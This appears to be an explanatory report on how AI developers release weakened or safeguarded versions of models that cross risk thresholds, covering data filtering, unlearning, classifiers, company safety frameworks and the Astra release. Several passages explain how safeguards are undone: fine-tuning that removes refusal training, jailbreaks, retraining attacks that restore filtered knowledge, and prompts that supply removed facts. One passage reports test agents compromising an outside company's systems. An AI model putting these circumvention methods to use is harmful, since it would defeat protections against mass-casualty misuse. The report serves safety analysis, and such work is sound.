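# Releasing weakened or safeguarded versions of AI models that cross a risk threshold

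## What a reduced version of a model is, and where the reduction can be made

A reduced version of an AI model is one that a developer offers the public in place of a more capable model it considers too dangerous to release as it stands. Before a release, developers of the most advanced models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many developers have set capability thresholds in advance, in documents called safety frameworks. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability beyond which the developer must apply stronger protection. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

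When tests show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, its developer can stop further training, keep the model off the market, or limit access to a few trusted users. It can also release a version that lacks the dangerous ability, or one that has the ability but includes safeguards that restrict its use. The *full model* is the developer's most capable configuration, without the reductions or safeguards of the public version. The *released version* is what the public gets instead.

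A developer can combine these options. In August and September 2026, OpenAI used all of them on one model, Astra, which it judged able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after agents on a hacking test compromised an outside company's systems (Astra was not involved). It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and prepared a general release with extra safeguards. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their own systems.

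That drawback arises because the abilities are dual-use, and the skill needed to find and repair a flaw can also be used to find and attack one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer that cannot give different users different abilities must either expose everyone to misuse or deny everyone the benefit. A reduced version is an attempt at an option between these two.

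### How developers build and serve a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The finished weights (also called parameters) are stored in a file as numbers, sometimes trillions of them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

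Developers train models in stages. During pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks in settings called environments and receives a reward for good results. An environment for programming might consist of a faulty program and an automatic check that the repair works. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pretraining, which matters for reduced versions because an outsider who obtains the weights can fine-tune the model too.

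In a hosted service, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can inspect every request before it reaches the model and every answer before it reaches the user. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the *model* from the *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The alternative to a hosted service is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and retrain the model.

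### Five places to intervene

A developer can make a reduction at any point along this path, starting with the training data. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before the model learns from it, using keyword lists or automatic classifiers that pick out material such as descriptions of attack methods. The case for acting this early is that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes as a common finding of several studies. But dangerous material is seldom easy to separate from useful material. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of leading AI developers, warns that removing everything with a possible harmful use would severely degrade a model for medicine, science and security work. A model may also develop a dangerous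 ability by combining harmless pieces of information that no filter would catch.

A developer can also limit the skills that a model practises. A model may have read a lot about software flaws without ever having practised exploiting one, and a developer can leave such exercises out of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and also filtered the training data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the two measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The separate effect of each measure cannot be determined from these scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at hacking, so it was "reduced" only relative to the model Moonshot could have published.

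A developer can also modify the finished weights. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, and it would save the developer from pretraining a second one. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), however, existing methods suppress a capability without removing it, and a few steps of fine-tuning tend to restore it. The paper proposes following unlearning with distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. A new network that starts from random weights and trains only on the unlearned model's answers learns the behaviour in those answers but not the suppressed capability. In the paper's experiments, such networks relearned the harmful material about as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

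A developer can also make the reduction in the service around the model. A classifier, here a separate system that checks for dangerous use, can examine the user's request, the model's answer or the activity inside the network. When it flags something, the service can block the answer, end the session, alert a human reviewer or send the request to a less capable model. The service can also check users' identities and give more access to those it has vetted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes in its system card as "two configurations" of one model, differ only in safeguards of this kind.

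The last place a developer can make the reduction is in the product and its features. A model that can browse the web, run code and work for hours on a task lets its user do more than the same model in a plain chat window. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that one model will perform differently on the same danger test depending on whether it has internet access and other tools. A developer can therefore reduce what users can achieve, without changing the model's weights, by withholding a tool or by confining the model to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot reach other systems.

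### A model that cannot, and a model that is stopped

These interventions fall into two kinds. A *weight-level reduction* keeps the dangerous capability out of the model's parameters or removes it, so that the model cannot do the task. Examples are filtering the training data, leaving out practice on the task, and unlearning or distillation when they succeed. A *service-level restriction* limits access to a capability the model still has, through classifiers, user checks or disabled features.

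Refusal training fits neither description neatly. It alters the weights, usually through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so that the model tends to decline dangerous requests, but it leaves the underlying ability in place. Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it, and that users can often get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to slip past safeguards. In terms of risk, a model with refusal training is therefore a capable model with a safeguard, even though the safeguard is in the weights.

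Researchers can find out which kind they are dealing with by trying to restore the ability. To test several removal methods, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 short passages from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and then measured how much of the ability had returned. Models that had never learned the subject resisted this retraining better than models that had unlearned it. Roland and colleagues add that an adversary with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the ability even from a filtered model. "Cannot" therefore means "cannot without a certain amount of retraining". A user can also sometimes supply the missing knowledge without retraining, by pasting it into the prompt.

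The difference matters most when the weights leave the developer's control. If a thief copies the weights behind a hosted service, the classifiers, user checks and disabled features stay on the company's servers. Refusal training is copied with the weights, but the thief can remove it with an afternoon of fine-tuning or less, and then has the full model or something very close to it. A company that relies on service-level restrictions therefore relies just as heavily on its own computer security. If the stolen model has a weight-level reduction, the thief has to rebuild what is missing. This protection holds only if the company keeps no unreduced copy within the thief's reach. Moonshot reported a score for a comparable model without the measures, so it had at least one such model.

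Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as having them stolen, except that the developer chooses to do it and everyone gets access at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is watching. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but downloaders don't have to use it. A reduction must therefore be in the parameters to survive an open release, which helps explain why Moonshot filtered its data while OpenAI and Anthropic, which host their models, put so much of their effort into barriers.

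A developer that keeps control of the weights can adjust a barrier after release. It can tighten a classifier the day after someone defeats it, loosen one that blocks too much, or lift one for a hospital or a security team. A weight-level reduction can't be adjusted this way. It takes the ability from defenders and attackers alike, and serving both groups would mean training a separate model for each, which Roland and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for the largest models. But barriers can also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt such tasks, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

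### Uplift, elicitation and helpful-only versions

To judge any of these reductions, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model is with and without the reduction. Developers usually measure this by uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains the term as help towards serious harm that malicious actors could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of a weapons project, some with the model and some without. The uplift is the difference in their success. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely on written and automated tests of the model alone, which give less direct evidence.

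A test of the model alone can also mislead, because refusals can lower the score and hide a dangerous ability. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and asks for the mistake. It has 156 questions, based on 52 procedures that are not available online. OpenAI's warning line is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with doctorates. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it had refused. If the adjustment simply drops those questions from the count, Astra refused roughly a quarter of the test. Both scores are above the line, so the refusals did not change the result. If the line had been 55%, they would have hidden a dangerous ability by keeping the unadjusted score below it.

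Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, added tools or extra training. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, and then to leave a margin, because the public often finds better techniques within months of a release. Developers commonly keep a helpful-only version, a copy of the model without refusal training, so that testers can see whether a harmless result comes from inability or refusal. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on running an online influence campaign, the ordinary version refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself. The ordinary version's refusal alone would not have shown whether the model was capable of it.

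A helpful-only version does not always show the most a model can do. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI used the higher score. Higher scores are better on this test, and the warning threshold was 0.60.

### Two open questions

Whether a reduced version is a sound response to a crossed threshold depends first on whether anyone can establish its risk separately from the full model's. This looks feasible for a weight-level reduction, because testers can try to draw the dangerous ability out of the same file the public will get. With a service-level restriction, the model still has the ability, and the risk depends on how long the safeguards hold against people trying to break them.

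The full model still exists when the public gets a reduced version. Employees may use it, selected partners may have access to it, and thieves may want it. It may also cause harm without any malicious user, by taking actions that nobody authorised. For this reason, OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra's use inside the company, which encrypted stored copies of the model and monitored its use of tools. Outsiders can rarely check such arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models used only within AI companies among those the public and policymakers know least about.

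## What safety frameworks and rules say about releasing a mitigated version

In most developers' safety frameworks, a capability threshold applies to what a model can do without its safeguards, but permission to release the model depends on the risk that remains with them on. A developer can therefore release a model that is over a threshold. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, an idea the evaluation organisation METR proposed in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their purpose as keeping the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level". A developer can try to meet that limit on risk without making the model less capable.

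### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

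Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). It also has thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with Californian law. That framework sorts cyber capability into Tier 1 and Tier 2.

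| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
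| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal alone |
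| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first concerns making attack tools, in particular "zero-day exploits", which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The second concerns running an attack from start to finish. A model that wrote zero-day exploits for human hackers to use would be Critical even if it could not run a whole attack itself.

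### Which version the developer tests

OpenAI tests the model it intends to release with much of its protection removed. Its testers use a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", the most capable settings, and the best available software for tool use. They also account for the access users will get. For example, if OpenAI planned to publish the weights, the testers might fine-tune the model as an outsider could. Refusal training and classifiers therefore cannot bring a model below the threshold, but reducing an ability in the weights can, provided the ability is really missing from the model OpenAI plans to release.

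The framework is inconsistent on this point, because it also lists data filtering and unlearning as possible safeguards for a model that has crossed the High threshold. OpenAI could treat a filtered model as one that never reached High, and then capability tests alone might be enough. If it instead treated the model as High with a safeguard, it would have to document how well the filtering works and what risk remains.

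Before 2025, OpenAI also repeated its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. The current framework drops this approach as "flawed" and requires a separate assessment of each safeguard. A low score on a model with safeguards may show only that the testers failed to get past them. The framework's most direct statement on reduced versions is in its list of changes, which says that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

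Under OpenAI's framework, a model that the company distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The framework has no equivalent clause for a model derived from one above the threshold. Such a model falls under the general rule, which covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI would have to test the derived model or show that the existing report covers it.

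Anthropic also defines its thresholds by what a model can do, but it defines the recommended protection by outcomes. At CB-1, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the weights. The argument covers the full model as well as the released version. A classifier can support only the part about products.

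### The conditions for release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, similarly bars the release of a model with too much remaining risk unless additional measures "sufficiently minimize risk". But it counts much smaller harms, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so a released version could in principle satisfy the Preparedness Framework and still fall short of this one.

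The Preparedness Framework is stricter about Critical models, which need safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release them. It also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides when the halt ends.

Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general ban of this kind. The 2024 version committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it assesses the risk that remains after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic made the change because it believes that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It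 still promises to delay development and release in certain situations, for instance if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself trigger a delay. At those thresholds, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, and to extend them to more uses at CB-2.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind took an approach similar to OpenAI's. It defined "critical capability levels" as points at which an unmitigated model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company could release a model that had reached one of these levels after an internal governance body accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

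Meta's February 2025 framework came closer to applying the threshold to the released version. A model's risk counted as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned form of release. The same weights could therefore be critical as a public download but not as a hosted service. Meta would not release a high-risk model until mitigations had lowered the risk to moderate.

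### European and American rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and its developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur, score more than negligibly higher on relevant quick tests of dangerous ability, or have any other known difference that could be expected to raise the risk. A model that qualifies does not need, for example, an evaluation by independent outsiders.

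This rule suits a small variant of a model that is already acceptable. It is less useful for a reduced version of a model that is too dangerous to release, because the full model cannot serve as the reference. The developer could instead compare it with an older, weaker model that has passed. But the reduced version is usually meant to be better than that model at everything except the dangerous subject, and the developer would have to show that those improvements do not raise the risk.

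California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic welcomed the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must count the computing power used for later fine-tuning when determining whether a model is large enough for the law to apply. These provisions determine what the developer has to disclose, but they do not set a safety standard for a reduced version.

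New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither state requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a reduced version.

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, and released

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had them, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

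Several results supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included material from the test, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

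The benchmark results come from Astra with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, not from the default public configuration. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public version refuses some of this work, including creating proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI did not give that version a lower rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, 3 September, describes Astra as its first Critical model and the most capable model it has broadly deployed. The company justified the release by judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

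It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first public warning about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating two weeks later, it still linked to the 2025 framework.

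OpenAI partly suspended work on Astra. It paused activities that did not meet its new security requirements and held back some large reinforcement-learning runs for future versions. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the main run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were the Critical standard that the framework called for. Its September announcement says the safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But the announcement does not specify how well the safeguards must perform on either aim, so an outsider could not use it to check the company's judgement.

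### Claude Mythos 5: lower ratings, tighter access

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 3.3 of its policy was in force, which had the same biological and chemical thresholds as version 3.4. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 and placed it in cyber Tier 1. It still restricted access to Mythos 5 and released the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 to the public.

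The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it could not have required this restriction on cyber grounds. It still allowed Anthropic to impose the restriction, because its specific promises to delay a model do not prevent the company from taking "cautionary action", such as declining to release a model, in other circumstances.

The public could therefore use the model with the more alarming rating, though its most advanced cyber abilities were held back. This does not show that either company misjudged its model, because their scales differ. OpenAI also has three numbered cyber tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework, and it defines Tier 3 almost identically to Critical. Anthropic's Tier 1 is on a separate two-tier scale. A model's formal rating is a poor guide to what its developer will release, and ratings from different developers are not directly comparable.

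### Who decides that mitigation is sufficient

The main advantage of these flexible rules is that developers can match the safeguards to the release, whether that is a hosted chatbot, a download or a service for vetted security teams. A ban on every release above a threshold would also have kept Astra from people who could use it to repair software. Anthropic says it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue.

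One objection is that the developer judges its own argument. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what result is good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI arranges outside tests of the safeguards if it considers the tests warranted and if good testers are available.

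Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must obtain a public outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

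The safeguards a developer must apply can also depend on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic allows similar reasoning in its Risk Reports, but the board and the Trust must approve any report in which the comparison with competitors plays a major role.

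OpenAI has begun to formalize its safety arguments. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. If a developer shares its written safety case, outsiders have something definite to check.

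Anthropic accepts much of the objection. In its policy, it acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment and mitigation are, and concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government.

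## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The value of filtering training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights depends on how cleanly a filter can separate dangerous text from useful text, and on how hard it is to put the knowledge back.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology, trained several language models with and without it, and then tried to restore the knowledge it had kept out. As a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they used facts about virology, genetics and laboratory methods that specialists consider related to biological weapons. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, measures this knowledge. Its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

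The pipeline starts with a keyword blocklist. A language model went through 15,231 of the papers and extracted scientific terms that seldom appear in general text. After a second check and the removal of terms that are just as common in ordinary biology, 6,178 remained. A simple program then searched about 410 million pretraining documents for these terms. The 91.58% of documents that contained fewer than two of them stayed in the training data without a neural network having to process them, which saved computation.

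The other documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. It scores the content of a whole passage, so it can clear an article that merely mentions a few suspicious words. This makes up for the crude blocklist, which contains ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In one test that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

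The last step is to train a new model from scratch on what remains. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, of which the first 500 billion were web text and the last 50 billion were more carefully selected material with a larger share of science. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach the same total.

The team compared two main filters. The strong one used no classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak one applied the same rule during pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering with the classifier in both phases required the most computing, but it added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

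A model can guess many WMDP-Bio answers, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%, where chance is 25%. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 percentage points, and the weak filter barely lowered it.

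The models were small and scored modestly even without a filter, and the questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. The experiment shows that a filter that takes little compute can keep a body of facts out of a model, but not how much that would reduce the danger from a far more capable one.

### Attempts to restore the knowledge

To test how well the filtering held up, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the papers that had been withheld from them. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and used roughly 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it substantially better than any model whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had failed within a few hundred steps.

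The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a network's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. This stability is useful for an open-weight release, since many people retrain downloaded models for innocent reasons and could accidentally undo a fragile safeguard.

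O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They expect the training material to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous texts would probably require rarer expertise. On this view, filtering works best against people who can rent computing power but can't assemble good training material.

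Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any special information.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

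A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens teaches a model to find and restate the part of a passage that answers a question. Filtering removes facts about one subject, but the model keeps this general skill and enough ordinary biology to understand a technical text.

O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can still use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers containing such knowledge. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the summary but trivial with it. Given the summary, the filtered models did well and models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. But no version withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

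This limit matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the uplift may be small, because a user with a search engine could find the same page without the model. That argument is convincing when the user needs a single fact from a single page, but less so when an agent works for hours, runs hundreds of searches and combines sources the user would not have known to look for.

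A filtered model can still use dangerous information that was removed from its training data if someone supplies it in the prompt. The developer of a hosted service could take advantage of this by connecting the model to a database of the removed material for vetted biologists only. Everyone else would use the same weights without the database. With open weights, the developer can't control what people put in the prompt.

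### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops a whole text. If an otherwise harmless article contains one dangerous paragraph, the filter must either let that paragraph through or discard the entire article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a finer method that filters individual tokens. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

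The two versions tried were masking and removal. In masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces each one so the model never sees it.

Labelling the tokens is the hard part, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers built a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token. They took its training examples from another model, in which they could link certain patterns of internal activity to medical topics. Even a slight rise in the share of wrong labels made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

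Token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. The effect of both grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After training on examples of refusals, the model declined medical questions twice as often as one trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

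The factor of 7,000 describes how far the filtered model lags behind. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead measured how much work it takes to catch up. They fine-tuned models of about one billion parameters on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
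| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi propose suppression, a method that uses some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which makes it worse at predicting that text. Suppression raised the amount of retraining needed about twentyfold, but it harmed the model's ability in biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

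A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel and a tiny fraction of the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of recovery. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it can answer specialised questions about their content. A claim that a filter withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without the test used to measure recovery.

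### Protein and genome models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of sentences. Researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new molecules. The models are small compared with chatbots, and developers typically publish the weights.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some. Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater in larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071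 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

Broader filters had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, a filter that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as many entries as one limited to viruses that infect humans, but it reduced performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost between $47 and $79. The computing cost is similar to that of one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which Maiwald and colleagues estimate at about $50. But the data is easier to get, because most viral sequences are in public databases and an attacker doesn't have to pay experts to collect them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controls on access to the models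 or to the data may also be necessary. Their results give some support to data controls, because their models needed sequences from a particular viral family to become good at predicting it.

The best-known filtered model in this field is Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues report that fine-tuning Evo 2 on excluded genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unknown how much ability the filter removed or how much of it fine-tuning restored. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that some relevant signals remain in the model even without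 fine-tuning.

In experiments on both language and protein models, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Results differ on whether it also becomes harder to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining, even as a share of their original training. In the token-filtering experiments, that share fell as models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the retraining needed after document filtering hardly changed between 113 million and one billion parameters. All these models are far smaller than the ones that cross capability thresholds. A much larger model might also learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, a possibility that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises about its own results.

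### Filtering by AI companies

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data for safety. According to O'Brien and colleagues, as of 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic then published some figures from their own experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it.

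In a model the researchers call medium-sized, the filter lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose or programming. The effect was modest, and the model scored only a little above chance even without the filter. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

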